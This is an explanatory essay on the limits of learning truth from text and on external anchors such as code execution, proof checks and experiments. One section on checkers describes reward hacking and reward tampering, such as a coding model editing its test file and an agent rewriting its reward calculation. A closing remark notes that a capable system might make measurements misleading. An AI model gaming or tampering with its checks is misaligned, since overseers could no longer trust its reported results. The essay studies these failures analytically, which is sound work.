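# Interaction with the world as an anchor for truth beyond text

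## Why text can leave a question open and what an outside check adds

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, learn most of what they can do from an enormous amount of text, including web pages, books, forum posts and program code. Much of this text is true, because people mostly write down things they believe, and many of those beliefs are correct. But it also contains mistakes, jokes, superstitions and advice that is now out of date. Sometimes the text supports two answers to a question, and a model then needs something other than more text to decide between them.

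When text leaves a question open, a check outside the text can often settle it. A computer can run the code, a proof checker can go through a proof line by line, and a laboratory can do the experiment. AI companies now rely on such checks to train models and to decide whether to believe their output. Judging whether the checks deserve that trust is harder than it looks, but one line of Python and one line of arithmetic are enough to explain the basic ideas.

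### What a model learns from text

In the first phase of training, pretraining, developers have the model predict each next token (a word or a piece of a word) in a huge collection of text, and adjust it so that the token the writer really used gets a higher probability. *PretrainRL* (2026), a paper on factual errors in language models, gives the standard formula for the quantity that training tries to make small:

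$$\mathcal{L} = -\,\mathbb{E}_{x \sim \mathcal{D}} \sum_{i} \log P(x_i \mid x_{<i}; \theta)$$

Here $\mathcal{D}$ is the collection of text, $x_i$ is the next token, $x_{<i}$ is everything before it in the passage, and $\theta$ stands for the model's adjustable numbers. The formula has no term for whether the writer was right. If 90 of 100 otherwise identical passages continue with one answer and 10 with another, the model does best by giving the two answers probabilities of about 90% and 10%, whichever is true.

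For most everyday questions, the usual answer in the text is also the correct one. *TruthfulQA* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021) tests models on 817 questions that some people get wrong because of a popular misconception. The paper uses the term "imitative falsehood" for a false answer that is likely in the training text. For example, when asked what happens if you smash a mirror, the largest version of GPT-3, a model OpenAI released in 2020, answered that you will have seven years of bad luck. The best model in the study was truthful on 58% of the questions, compared with 94% for a human, and the largest models generally did worse than smaller ones. One would expect this if the larger models had learned their training text better, though the questions may also have exploited other weaknesses.

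Those models are long obsolete, and later stages of training have reduced this sort of error, but the pressure that produced it remains part of pretraining. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) prove that fitting a model to text leads to some errors even when every sentence in the text is true. For example, they asked the language model DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's date of birth three times, and it gave three different wrong dates. Birthdays follow no pattern that a model could work out, so it has to guess when a date appears once or never in its training text.

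### A tie: round(2.5)

Text can leave a question open even when there is plenty of it, not only when a fact such as a birthday is missing. In the programming language Python, the function `round` rounds a number to the nearest whole number. Some web pages give the result of `round(2.5)` as 3 and others give it as 2. Each answer is right for one version of the language, because the function changed between versions 2 and 3. Python's release notes for version 3.0 use this number to explain that halfway cases now go to the nearest even number, so the result is 2 where it used to be 3 (strictly, 3.0). Dickinson (2009), a Python developer, called the change "particularly evil" on the project's bug tracker, because the value changes silently and only for a few inputs. A program moved to the new version keeps running but occasionally gives a different total.

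Suppose a user asks what `round(2.5)` gives on their own machine, and nothing in the conversation reveals their Python version. Pages about `round` support both 2 and 3, depending on the version, but only one answer can be right for that machine. The available text is tied when it supports two incompatible claims equally well. Python 3 is much more common today, so 2 is usually the better bet. The two answers are exactly tied only when other clues offset this, for example when the user maintains an old accounting system that might or might not have moved to Python 3. More pages about `round` would not help, because none of them is about this machine.

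Running the line settles the question, but only for the interpreter (the program that executes Python code) that runs it. If a chatbot runs `round(2.5)` in its own sandbox, an isolated computer that the company provides, and gets 2, this shows only what the sandbox returns, and the user's machine may still give 3.

In *LibEvoBench*, Cipollone, Titov and colleagues (2026) tested models on 29 versions of three widely used Python libraries, PyTorch, NumPy and SciPy. Between a third and 71% of the functions in each library changed, appeared or disappeared across those versions. Without tools, even GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 5 to 10 points lower on those functions than on the stable ones. The models rarely invented functions, and when they chose the wrong one, it was usually real. A persistent share of their mistakes in function arguments would have been correct in another version. Adding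 the version number to the prompt did not measurably improve accuracy, but adding a description from the documentation, with the function's name removed, raised it by 10 to 20 points. So these models had read about many versions without learning to keep them apart, though the right text still helped.

In *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, Krestnikov (2026) trained small models from scratch on 5,000 mathematics problems, each of which appeared once with a correct solution and once with a wrong one, so that neither was more frequent. When the wrong solutions contained random errors, a model with 86 million parameters gave the correct solution 59% of the probability. Copying the frequencies in the text would give 50%, and the smaller models did no better than that. When the wrong solutions all followed one consistent false rule, the 86-million-parameter model gave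 the correct solution 48.8%, with the small shortfall below 50% due to the false solutions being slightly shorter. The model therefore did not favor the correct solution when the false one was equally frequent and equally orderly. This result did not hold for every false rule. One that corrupted only the first multiplication in each problem left the correct solution at 55.6%, and Krestnikov has no measured explanation for the difference. The models are also tiny by commercial standards.

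### What counts as an anchor

An anchor is a signal that depends on the fact in question, but not through what people have written about it. For example, the output of `round(2.5)` depends on the interpreter's code, and it would be the same even if every web page on the subject were wrong.

Anchors come in several kinds:

- a tool result, such as the value that a calculator, a database or a thermometer returns when a model calls it
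- code execution, in which a computer runs a program, often against a test suite (a set of inputs together with the outputs that a correct program should give)
- a proof check, in which a proof assistant such as Lean tests whether every step of a formal proof follows from the rules of its logic
- an experiment, in which a person or a robot sets up some conditions and measures the outcome, as when an assay shows whether a compound binds to a protein
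- feedback from an environment, in which an agent acts and something follows, such as a web form going through or a robot arm dropping a cup

A proof check differs from the other checks because it is computation, not observation. The kernel, the small core of a proof assistant that decides whether a formal proof is accepted, examines nothing outside the computer. In *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies, Gupta and Joshi (2026) point out that Lean's kernel certifies only that a proof establishes the formal statement, not that the statement captures the problem people had in mind. A proof check is still an anchor because its verdict depends on whether the steps follow, not on what mathematicians have written about the theorem.

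Web search is not on the list, although chatbots use it as a tool, because it mostly returns more text. New text can settle a question if it carries information that the old text lacked, as the library documentation did for Cipollone and colleagues. But search results depend on what people have published, and people can publish falsehoods on purpose. NewsGuard, which rates the reliability of news sites, tests chatbots on false claims in the news. According to its report *AI False Information Rate Nearly Doubles in One Year* (2025), ten leading tools repeated such claims 18% of the time in August 2024 and 35% of the time a year later. Over the same year, as the tools adopted live search, the share of questions they declined to answer fell from 31% to zero. NewsGuard sees this as a trade-off, since tools that used to decline now answer from whatever they find.

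A more recent test had better results, though its questions and scoring differ from those of the 2025 audit, so the two do not show a trend. In *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026), the American broadcaster NPR and NewsGuard asked six chatbots with web access 30 questions about false stories from Russia, China and Iran. The chatbots debunked the stories about three-quarters of the time and failed less often than ordinary search results did. NPR also describes a working paper by Morgan Wack, of the University of Zurich, which found that AI tools give inaccurate information more often when there are many questionable sources and few reliable ones. Source quality also mattered in a larger test. Stanford's *AI Chatbots Struggle at Fact-Checking, but Curated Evidence Can Help* describes 15 models that did poorly at predicting fact-checkers' ratings of more than 6,000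 claims, even with web search.

### How a checker can accept the wrong thing

A checker is a program, instrument or procedure that produces an anchor, such as a test suite, proof checker or assay. The usual term in the machine-learning literature is "verifier". The overseer is the person, team or system that receives the anchor and decides whether to accept an AI system's claims and work.

Checkers sometimes reject correct answers and accept wrong ones. A program that compares answers character by character may reject "0.5" because the answer key has "1/2". For an overseer, the more dangerous mistake is usually a false pass, in which the checker accepts a wrong claim or bad work. Some false passes come from bugs. Gupta and Joshi describe a mathematics checker that accepted answers off by one whenever the correct answer was 10,000 or more. They also report that a language model used as a checker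 can accept an answer that contains only a colon.

A checker can also give a false pass when it works correctly. *claimcheck* (Amster, Baker and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a program that is supposed to sort a list. Its formal specification requires the output to be in increasing order, and a proof checker confirms that the program meets it. But a program that always returns an empty list would also pass, because an empty list cannot be out of order. The specification left out the requirement that the output contain the same items as the input. This difference between what a checker tests and what people want to know is the specification gap. It is easy to create by accident and hard to notice afterwards. One part of the paper's benchmark contains 182 program contracts that did not match their English descriptions, and all of them passed formal verification. The chatbot's sandbox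 had a similar gap, since it tested one interpreter when the user wanted to know about another.

These mistakes matter more when the checker's results are used to train the model. *Tulu 3* (2024), a paper on training open language models, introduced the name reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) for training in which a program checks each answer and the result is the reward. A correct answer earns a fixed number of points and any other answer earns zero. In a common version, the model writes a group of answers to the same question, the checker scores each one, and training makes the answers that scored above the group's average more likely. If two of eight answers pass, those two become more likely. The method needs no human to grade the answers, and most open models built for reasoning now depend on it. But as Gupta and Joshi observe, the training reinforces whatever the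 checker accepts, including wrong answers it passes by mistake.

Reward hacking occurs when a model learns to score well on a checker without doing what the checker was meant to measure. Near-synonyms include specification gaming and reward gaming. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) traces it to compression. People want many things from an answer, but the checker reduces them to one number, so very different pieces of work can earn the same score. For example, a checker that reads only the last line gives the same score to a model that reasons its way to the right answer and one that guesses it and makes up the reasoning afterwards.

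A model can also tamper with the check by changing the checker, the sensor or its data so that the reading no longer reflects the fact. A coding model that edits the test file is tampering, whereas one that writes a program only to suit the tests is hacking the reward. In *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2019) distinguish interference with the reward calculation from interference with the information that goes into it. In a hypothetical example of the first kind, an agent that receives wireless updates from its manufacturer designs its own update, which keeps its reward at the maximum.

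Gaming a reward and tampering with it have different remedies. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) treats the gaming of a badly specified reward as a problem that a more accurate reward could in principle solve. A more accurate reward does not prevent tampering, which calls for stronger protection of the hardware and software that compute the reward.

### How much a pass is worth

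All of this bears on one practical question. A claim has passed a check; how much more should the overseer believe it? The answer is a form of Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for revising a probability in the light of evidence:

$$\text{odds after a pass} = \text{odds before} \times \frac{P(\text{pass if true})}{P(\text{pass if false})}$$

The odds of a claim are the probability that it is true divided by the probability that it is false, so a 50% chance is odds of 1 and a 75% chance is odds of 3. The fraction on the right is the likelihood ratio. For a medical test, it is the true-positive rate divided by the false-positive rate (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Bayes’ Theorem*, 2003).

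Suppose the overseer starts at even odds, and the checker passes 95% of true claims and 5% of false ones. A pass multiplies the odds that a claim is true by 0.95/0.05 = 19, which raises the probability from 50% to 95%. If a model has trained against the checker and learned what gets through, the false-pass rate may rise to 50%. A pass then multiplies the odds by only 0.95/0.50 = 1.9, which raises the probability to about 66%, even though the overseer sees the same message in both cases.

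A failed check keeps most of its value as evidence. With the leaky checker, a true claim still fails only 5% of the time and a false one fails 50% of the time, so a failure lowers a 50% chance that the claim is true to about 9%. The checker is therefore still useful for rejecting work, even though a pass now means little.

The result also depends on how likely the claim was before the check. If only one claim in ten is true to begin with, a pass from the good checker (19 to 1) raises the probability to about 68%, rather than 95%.

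Real checkers vary widely in how much their approval supports an answer. Gupta and Joshi report that on MATH-500, a set of competition problems, a language model used as a checker passed 33.6% of wrong answers and rejected 16.2% of correct ones. A correct answer was therefore about 2.5 times as likely to pass as a wrong one, so a pass would raise the probability that an answer is correct from 50% to 71%. A rule-based checker on the same problems rejected 10.4% of correct answers and passed no wrong ones. Using zero as the rate of passing wrong answers makes the formula yield certainty, which no finite test can justify. The checker that accepted answers off by one would also have passed no wrong answers on any problem set with small answers.

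When text supports both answers equally, the likelihood ratio is 1. Pages that give 2 and pages that give 3 would both exist whichever version the user has, so finding them doesn't change the odds. Running the code in the chatbot's sandbox doesn't change them either, because it prints 2 whether the user has version 2 or version 3. The output is accurate for the sandbox's interpreter, but it isn't evidence about the user's machine. Running the same line of code on that machine would be close to decisive.

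A grounded claim is backed by the result of a check that could have contradicted it. An ungrounded claim is backed only by the model's own judgement or other text. Whether a claim is grounded depends on its backing, not on whether it is true. For example, a model that correctly names the capital of France from memory is making an ungrounded claim. If a program passes a test suite, the claim that it works is grounded, but the program may still be broken if the tests were careless.

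Researchers disagree about how necessary outside checks are. Some think that enough text already settles most of what people want to know. Others think text leaves too much open and that AI systems should learn mainly from the consequences of their actions. Another concern is that a capable enough system could learn to make the measurements used in these checks misleading.

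## How much of the truth can be learned from text alone

Arguments about what a model can learn from text often treat two questions as one. The first is whether a model can learn from text what sentences mean, so that its word "coconut" is connected to coconuts. The second is whether it can learn from text which sentences are true.

Mandelkern and Linzen (2024), in *Do Language Models' Words Refer?*, give an example of a statement that is meaningful but false. A student called Luke, who has read a single sentence about the mathematician Giuseppe Peano, texts a friend that Peano proved arithmetic incomplete. His message is about Peano, but it is false because the proof was Kurt Gödel's. A system described by Kalai and colleagues illustrates the opposite case. It consists of a question-and-answer database and a calculator, and it outputs "I don't know" for everything else. If the database is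 correct, the system never outputs a falsehood, yet few people would say it understands gold just because it can return the chemical symbol.

A model might learn from text to produce true sentences even if text could not teach it what they mean, and a model whose words refer to real things may still be wrong about those things.

### The octopus argument

The best-known argument against learning meaning from text is a thought experiment about an octopus in *Climbing towards NLU* (natural language understanding; Bender and Koller, 2020). The paper first defines form as the observable part of language, such as letters or sounds. It defines meaning as a relation $M \subseteq E \times I$, where $E$ is the set of expressions and $I$ is the set of communicative intents, the things people use expressions to get across. On this definition, understanding an expression means working out the intent behind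 it.

In the story, two English speakers, A and B, live on separate desert islands and send each other messages through an undersea cable. A very intelligent octopus, O, taps the cable. O knows no English but is good at statistics, and it eventually learns to predict how B will answer A. One day O cuts the cable and replies in B's place. This works for small talk. Then A sends instructions for a coconut catapult and asks for B's suggestions. O doesn't know what "coconut" or "rope" refers to, so it replies "Cool idea, great job!", which B often used to say. Finally, a bear chases A, who asks how to make a weapon from a few sticks, and O can't give any useful advice.

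O has learned which strings tend to follow which, but nothing in the strings connects the word "rope" with actual rope. More listening would not help, because each new message is more evidence of the same kind. Bender and Koller make the same point with a model that is trained on all the Java code on GitHub, without any inputs or outputs, and must then run a program. They call the test ridiculous and unfair because the training data left out what the test requires.

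In 2019, Bender and Koller typed a plea for help with a bear into GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, which replied, "You're not going to get away with this!" A current chatbot gives sensible advice about bears. Bender and Koller expected that a system without meaning would need a stored reply for every situation, but today's models can handle requests that nobody has made before. The argument has held up poorly as a forecast of behavior, but its claim about meaning is harder to refute. A good answer doesn't prove that a system has recovered anyone's intent, and the models that give good answers have had other training besides text.

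Bender and Koller also cite research on children, including an experiment in which infants learning English picked up Mandarin speech sounds from short sessions with a live speaker, but not from Mandarin television or radio. This result transfers poorly to language models, which do pick up grammar from text that nobody addressed to them.

"Climbing towards NLU" acknowledges that public Java code includes test suites with their expected outputs, so a learner that could recognize the tests would have some indirect access to what the code does. Other text provides similar access. Python's release notes give the result of `round(2.5)`, which somebody knew from running or designing the function.

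### What a stock of test results can settle

*Provable Limitations of Acquiring Meaning from Ungrounded Form* (Merrill, Goldberg and colleagues, 2021) examines how much a learner could get from such records in programming languages and other formal languages. Programmers write lines such as `assert x == 3` when they expect them to hold, so a large body of code contains evidence about which expressions have the same value. The paper gives its learner much more than this patchy evidence by allowing assertion queries. The learner picks two expressions, $e$ and $e'$, and a context $\kappa$ (the code before and after them), asks whether the expressions have the same value there, and always receives a correct answer.

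$$\aleph_L(e, e' \mid \kappa) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } e \text{ and } e' \text{ have the same value in } \kappa \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The learner must give each expression a representation after finitely many queries. A second program, which cannot make queries, must then tell from the representations alone whether two expressions are equal in any given context. Merrill and colleagues say that a class of languages can be emulated if one learner can do this for every language in the class.

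Emulation works when every expression has the same value wherever it is valid, as in simple arithmetic. The paper calls this property strong transparency. The learner goes through all possible strings in a fixed order, checks whether each one equals the target expression, and stops at the first that does. The search always stops because every expression equals itself. The position of the matching string becomes the target's representation. The search stops at the same string for "2+2" and "1+3", and at a different one for "2+3".

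Emulation can fail when the value of an expression depends on its context. The counterexample is a family of small Python programs:

```
def leq():
    return n < M
print(leq())
```

Here `n` is a number written out in the program, and `M` is a fixed value, possibly infinite, that the learner doesn't know. The learner has to work out when `leq()` is the same as `True`. Suppose it asks about every `n` up to 1,000, and the answer is "equal" each time. `M` could be infinite, or it could be 1,001, in which case the answer would first change at `n` = 1,001. As long as every answer is "equal", asking about more values can't settle whether `M` is infinite, because a larger finite `M` would also fit the answers.

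Merrill and colleagues say they prove nothing about natural languages, though they expect those to be harder still. Their result also applies only when the learner must be right in all of infinitely many contexts. If `n` can't exceed a million, the learner can find out all it needs about `M` in about 20 queries by repeatedly halving the range.

A learner with a computer would face the same tie, because running the program for every `n` up to 1,000 gives exactly the same information as the queries. The limit therefore doesn't come from text as such. But the computer lets the learner run the program again when someone asks about 5,000. The theorem rules out finishing all the learning in advance, but not checking each case as it comes up.

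### What a message leaves out

People leave much more unsaid than programmers do. In August 2026, Cheng and Cotterell (2026), in *A Formal Limitation on Learning Human Language from Textual Corpora*, worked out what this costs a listener who has only the words. They treat the intended meaning $M$, the context $C$ and the utterance $U$ as random variables, and measure uncertainty by entropy, $H$. The listener's remaining uncertainty about the meaning has two parts:

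$$H(M \mid U) = H(M \mid U, C) + I(M; C \mid U)$$

The term $H(M \mid U, C)$ is the ambiguity that would remain even with the full context, and Cheng and Cotterell assume that it is usually small. The term $I(M; C \mid U)$ is the part that only the context can resolve. They then derive a ceiling on $p$, the probability of recovering the right meaning from any representation of the utterance:

$$p \le 1 - \frac{H(M \mid U) - H_2(p)}{\log(|\mathcal{M}| - 1)}$$

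Here $|\mathcal{M}|$ is the number of possible meanings and $H_2(p)$ is the entropy of a yes-or-no event with probability $p$. Suppose a café sells eight equally popular drinks and a customer asks for "the usual". The words leave 3 bits of uncertainty, so the formula limits the chance of naming the right drink to one in eight, the same as a blind guess. A barista who recognizes the customer and remembers their order has no uncertainty.

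The paper tests the bound on Mandarin, whose speakers often drop a pronoun when the situation makes it obvious. For 904,996 lines of television subtitles, about a fifth of them missing their pronoun, the estimated ceiling on accuracy is about 93%. A simple rule that copies the pronoun if there is one and otherwise guesses "I" is right 85% of the time. Cheng and Cotterell trained decoders on the internal activations of six models with 2 to 14 billion parameters, and no decoder did much better than the rule. They could not test larger models.

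Despite the paper's title, the theorem limits what a listener can decode from one utterance without its surroundings, not what a whole corpus contains. The context in the paper's formula includes the earlier conversation, which a chatbot usually has, and a novel normally tells the reader who is at the table. Three of the six models had also trained on images, and they had the same trouble when given only the bare line. The models lacked information about the situation at hand, which different training would not have supplied. The same problem arises when a user asks about `round(2.5)` without naming a Python version, and the easiest remedy is to ask which version they use.

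### Whether text identifies the truth

Suppose now that a model has no trouble with meaning. It still has to tell true sentences from false ones, and Bouyamourn (2023), in *Why LLMs Hallucinate, And How To Get (Evidential) Closure*, argues that ordinary training gives it no way to do so. Let $V$ be an assignment of "true" or "false" to every possible state of the world. A model estimates the probability of a sentence $x$ from its corpus $C$ and the prompt $P$, and $V$ plays no part in the calculation:

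$$\hat{f}(x \mid C, P, V) = \hat{f}(x \mid C, P) \quad \text{for every } V$$

If the facts changed but the corpus did not, a model trained on it would produce the same output. Statisticians would say that the data do not identify the unknown quantity. Even a corpus of only true sentences would not be enough, because a model can write sentences that are not in the corpus, and a new sentence could be true or false consistently with everything in it. For example, a model trained only on accurate biographies can still combine them into a false one.

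The proof is valid, but it holds the corpus fixed while the facts vary, and in reality the corpus changes with the facts. Bouyamourn's example is the 2020 US presidential election. If Donald Trump had won, newspapers that November would have carried different stories, and a model trained on them would give a different answer. Text is evidence about a fact to the extent that the fact influenced what people wrote. Bouyamourn partly concedes this in a footnote, noting that encyclopedia authors have already turned information about the world into text. Training on text still doesn't guarantee true answers, and facts that left little or no trace in writing remain a real problem.

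For those facts, researchers have put a number on the problem. Kalai and Vempala (2024), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, consider facts that follow no rule, such as who had a tuna sandwich at which restaurant last Tuesday. They prove that a model fitted well to text will invent such facts at a rate close to the share of them that appear exactly once in its training data. Kalai and colleagues later extended the result to models that answer questions and can reply "I don't know". With at least 99% probability,

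$$\text{error rate} \ge s - \frac{2}{w} - \frac{6\ln N + 35}{\sqrt{N}} - m$$

Here $N$ is the number of training examples. The singleton rate, $s$, is the share of those examples whose question gets an answer exactly once. Each question has at least $w$ possible wrong answers. The last term, $m$, measures miscalibration, which is the mismatch between the model's probabilities and the frequencies in the text. Pretraining pushes $m$ toward zero.

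Suppose the training data contain 100 million people's birthdays, and 20% of those birthdays appear only once. Each person has 364 possible wrong dates, so the second term is about 0.5%, and the third is about 1.5%. A well-calibrated model therefore gets at least 18% of birthdays wrong. Kalai and colleagues also prove that a suitable learner can keep its error rate from going much above 20%, so the bound is nearly exact.

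The birthdays a model has seen only once can be used to estimate its error rate. If a fifth of the birthdays in a large sample appear only once, then roughly a fifth of the next ones will belong to people who are not in the sample, an estimate that goes back to Alan Turing. A calibrated model devotes about the same share of its output to those unseen people, and it can only guess their birthdays.

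The bound applies only to base models, which have had pretraining alone. A model can avoid it by admitting ignorance, as the database with the calculator does, although Kalai and colleagues argue that most benchmarks discourage this by rewarding guesses. Admitting ignorance prevents a false statement, but the birthday remains unknown. The bound doesn't cover facts that follow a rule. Kalai and Vempala see no statistical reason for a model to get 572 < 120,523 wrong, since it can learn how to compare numbers from other examples. They also exempt the titles of published articles, because most of these appear in many places. When models invent references, the cause must therefore be something else, such as limited capacity.

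### A record left by people who looked

In *On eavesdropping octopuses and stochastic parrots*, Gomes and Shyam (2024) support learning from text by pointing out that people have spent centuries observing, experimenting and writing down what they found. They argue that knowledge can serve as evidence for further knowledge, so someone who has the results need not repeat the observations. Most people know that Antarctica is cold in this way. The argument works best when the reader can tell which sentences record knowledge, but a training corpus mixes those with rumor and fiction.

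Mandelkern and Linzen defend a similar view about meaning. They draw on externalism, the view in the philosophy of language that what a word refers to depends on the word's history in a community and not on what the speaker knows. If someone who can't tell an elm from a beech points at an elm and says "This is a beech", the statement is false, so the speaker's word "beech" still refers to beeches. Similarly, someone whose only substantive belief about Peano is wrong can still refer to him. The words in a training corpus also have such histories, so a model that uses them may refer to the same things. By contrast, if ants happened to trace a sentence about Peano in the sand, the pattern would not refer to him, because the ants have no connection to the name's history.

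It remains open whether a model belongs to a language community in the right way, and Mandelkern and Linzen don't claim to have a decisive argument that it does. Baggio and Murphy (2024), in *On the referential capacity of language models*, reply from the internalist tradition, which locates meaning in the speaker's mind. The dispute matters less for the question of truth than it seems to, because if externalism is right, reference is easy precisely because a speaker can refer to something while being wrong about nearly everything.

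In *The Vector Grounding Problem*, Coelho Mollo and Millière reach a similar conclusion by a different route, which comes closer to being testable by experiment. For them, reference depends on whether training has selected a system's internal states for carrying information about the world that helps the system succeed. They think that training a model to predict text may sometimes do this. A body is neither necessary nor sufficient for reference. A language model that only translates commands for a robot gains no new ability to refer just because the robot moves.

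### What researchers have found inside models

The clearest demonstration that prediction can produce such states came from the board game Othello. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a small model on transcripts of about 20 million random games. The transcripts listed only the squares that players chose, without the rules or a picture of the board. After training, the model almost never predicted an illegal move. The researchers then trained a probe, a small separate network that tries to read a property from a model's activations, to report whether each square was empty, black or white. The probe was wrong on under 2% of squares, while one trained the same way on an untrained network was wrong on about a quarter. When the researchers altered the activations so that a disc changed color, the model's predicted moves changed to suit the altered board.

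A model can make good predictions from an accurate picture of the world or from a collection of shortcuts, and the predictions alone aren't enough to tell which. In a later study, *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (2024), Vafa, Chen and colleagues trained models on directions for New York taxi rides. The models nearly always proposed legal turns, but the street map implied by their output contained streets that don't exist, and their routes often failed when the researchers forced a detour. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025), Vafa, Chang and colleagues trained a model on the orbits of planets. It predicted the orbits well, but when they adapted it to predict forces, it did not arrive at Newton's law of gravitation.

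Othello is also an unusually easy case, because a list of moves completely determines the position and the transcripts contained no mistakes. In the terms used for Merrill's programs, there was no hidden `M`, whereas ordinary text leaves out most of the situation it describes.

Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) proposed more broadly in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* that models' internal representations converge as the models improve, because photographs and sentences are both products of the same world. To test this, they used captioned Wikipedia images and compared which captions a language model placed closest to each caption with which images a vision model placed closest to the matching image. Better language models agreed more with the vision models, but the best agreement was only about 0.16 on a scale from 0 to 1, and they leave open whether this is a lot or a little. Gröger,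 Wen and Brbić (2026) found that network size inflates such similarity scores. After they corrected for this, most of the apparent convergence in overall structure disappeared, though some agreement about which items are close neighbors remained.

Even if models converged fully, they would mainly agree on which things resemble each other. If every encyclopedia repeated the same myth, models trained on them could agree perfectly and all be wrong.

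In *The Geometry of Truth* (2023), Marks and Tegmark gave language models simple true and false statements, such as which country a city is in, and found that a single direction in the activations largely separated the true ones from the false. A direction found on one topic often worked on others, and pushing the activations along it could make a model treat a false statement as true. Kalai and Vempala see no conflict between such results and their own theorem, because a model trained only to predict text should produce plausible falsehoods even if its activations distinguish them from true statements.

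These directions proved less stable than they first looked. *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models* (Levinstein and Herrmann, 2023) showed that earlier probes failed on statements containing "not". *Truth is Universal* (Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler, 2024) fixed much of this problem by using two directions, one of which accounts for negation. Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026) reported that a model may represent a statement as factual at the start of a conversation and as non-factual by the end, for example after role-play.

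In all this work, people used what they already knew to label the example statements as true or false. The probe finds whatever best matches those labels. On questions that people can answer, this could be truth or what well-informed people believe, since the labels would be the same either way.

### Searching for truth by consistency alone

Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022) tried to do without labels. If truth has a special structure, perhaps that structure is enough to find it. The method in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* turns each question into two statements, one that answers yes ($x^+$) and one that answers no ($x^-$). A probe reads the model's activations on each and gives a probability, $p$, that the statement is true. Training then minimizes

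$$\left[p(x^+) - (1 - p(x^-))\right]^2 + \min\{p(x^+),\, p(x^-)\}^2$$

The first term is small when the two probabilities add up to one, as they should for a statement and its negation. The second term stops the probe from assigning 50% to everything. Across six models and ten sets of questions, the probes were right about 71% of the time, compared with 67% for the models' ordinary answers. The models are long out of date, but the idea was striking because the method used no information about which answers were correct.

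The formula gives the same score if "true" and "false" are swapped throughout, so the probe sorts the statements into two groups without indicating which group is the true one. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023) also proved, in *Challenges with Unsupervised LLM Knowledge Discovery*, that for any yes-or-no feature of the questions, some probe tracks that feature and gets a perfect score, so a perfect score doesn't show that a probe tracks truth.

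In one experiment, the researchers used prompts about whether a film review was positive and added either "banana" or "shed" at random to the end of each. The table compares a probe that tracks the right answer with one that tracks the added word. Each cell gives the probability for "the review is positive", then for "the review is negative".

| Review | Added word | Probe that tracks the answer | Probe that tracks the word |
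|---|---|---|---|
| Praise | banana | 1, 0 | 1, 0 |
| Praise | shed | 1, 0 | 0, 1 |
| Complaint | banana | 0, 1 | 1, 0 |
| Complaint | shed | 0, 1 | 0, 1 |

In every row, both pairs add up to one and contain a zero, so both probes have a loss of exactly zero. Yet they give opposite answers for half the reviews. When Farquhar and colleagues ran the method on real models, it often found the added word instead of the reviewer's opinion. In another version, they inserted the view of a character called Alice, and the probe's output tended to match her view.

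The same tie occurs inside the model. Consistency supports "this direction is truth" and "this direction is Alice's opinion" equally well, because Alice's opinions are consistent too. Both probes would still score perfectly on more reviews of the same kind. A single label from the second or third row of the table, where the probes disagree, would be enough to tell them apart. On harder questions, a probe may track what experts believe instead of what is true. Telling those apart requires a question that the experts get wrong and whose answer someone can check.

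The theorem shows only that suitable probes exist as mathematical functions. Whether training finds one depends on what the model represents and how prominently. Burns and colleagues had early success on ordinary reviews because the reviewer's opinion is the most prominent feature there. Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025) got much further with a related method in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*. They had a model label examples so that the labels predicted one another without contradiction, then trained it on those labels. This worked about as well as training on correct labels for TruthfulQA and school mathematics, but did no better than chance on an invented, arbitrary preference for poems that mention the sun. Consistency brings out concepts that are already prominent in a model. Truth is one of them for many everyday questions, but the method gives no way to tell when it isn't.

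### What would move each side

People who doubt that a model can learn truth from text alone should change their minds if a model trained only on text can beat chance where true and false claims are equally common and equally systematic. Krestnikov's tiny models could not. They favored correct mathematics over random errors, but not over one consistent false rule. Defenders of text can reasonably reply that few falsehoods in a large corpus are isolated from other claims. A false rule of arithmetic will eventually conflict with recorded receipts, and a flat Earth conflicts with flight times. A larger model trained on more varied text may be better at detecting these conflicts. This suggests separately testing falsehoods that conflict with much else that people have written and falsehoods that conflict with nothing else, such as a wrong birthday. Defenders should expect a large model to do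 well on the first kind, but they have no reason to expect it to do well on the second.

Defenders of text should weaken their claim if some class of errors stays level as the amount of text grows, then falls sharply after a little feedback from outside text. A fair comparison would give a second model an equal amount of new, relevant text instead, since new information of any sort can help. Such errors are likely to appear in questions about what would happen if someone did something new, because text mostly records what people have already seen and tried.

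The performance of current frontier models can't show how much of the truth can be learned from text alone, because developers no longer train them on text alone. Cheng and Cotterell note that training on human ratings now routinely follows pretraining. Many models also learn from images, and from programs that check their answers. Only some of these additions count as anchors. A test suite does because it adds the result of running the code, but a rater who only reads an answer and judges how convincing it is adds another human opinion. Even models that have only been pretrained no longer show what text alone can teach, because recent web pages contain plenty of output from earlier models that had such feedback.

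## The case for learning from consequences instead of human judgement

*Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), by David Silver and Richard Sutton, argues that AI has already taken most of what it can from human writing and human ratings. Silver and Sutton are pioneers of reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error to earn more reward. They base their research program on the difference between a human rating and a measured result, and expect future systems to learn mainly from what happens when they act. They think useful human text is running out, and that new knowledge, such as a theorem nobody has proved yet, isn't in any collection of text.

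### What they mean by experience

Most chatbots handle one conversation at a time and carry little over to the next. Silver and Sutton want an agent to have a single stream of experience that continues for months or years, so that it can correct itself and work toward distant goals. For instance, a health agent connected to a user's wearable devices could follow their sleep and activity over many months and change advice that isn't working.

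The agent should also do more than exchange text with people. It might run code, use a computer through the ordinary screen and mouse, point a telescope, or control a robotic arm in a laboratory. Its observations would then include the results of its own actions.

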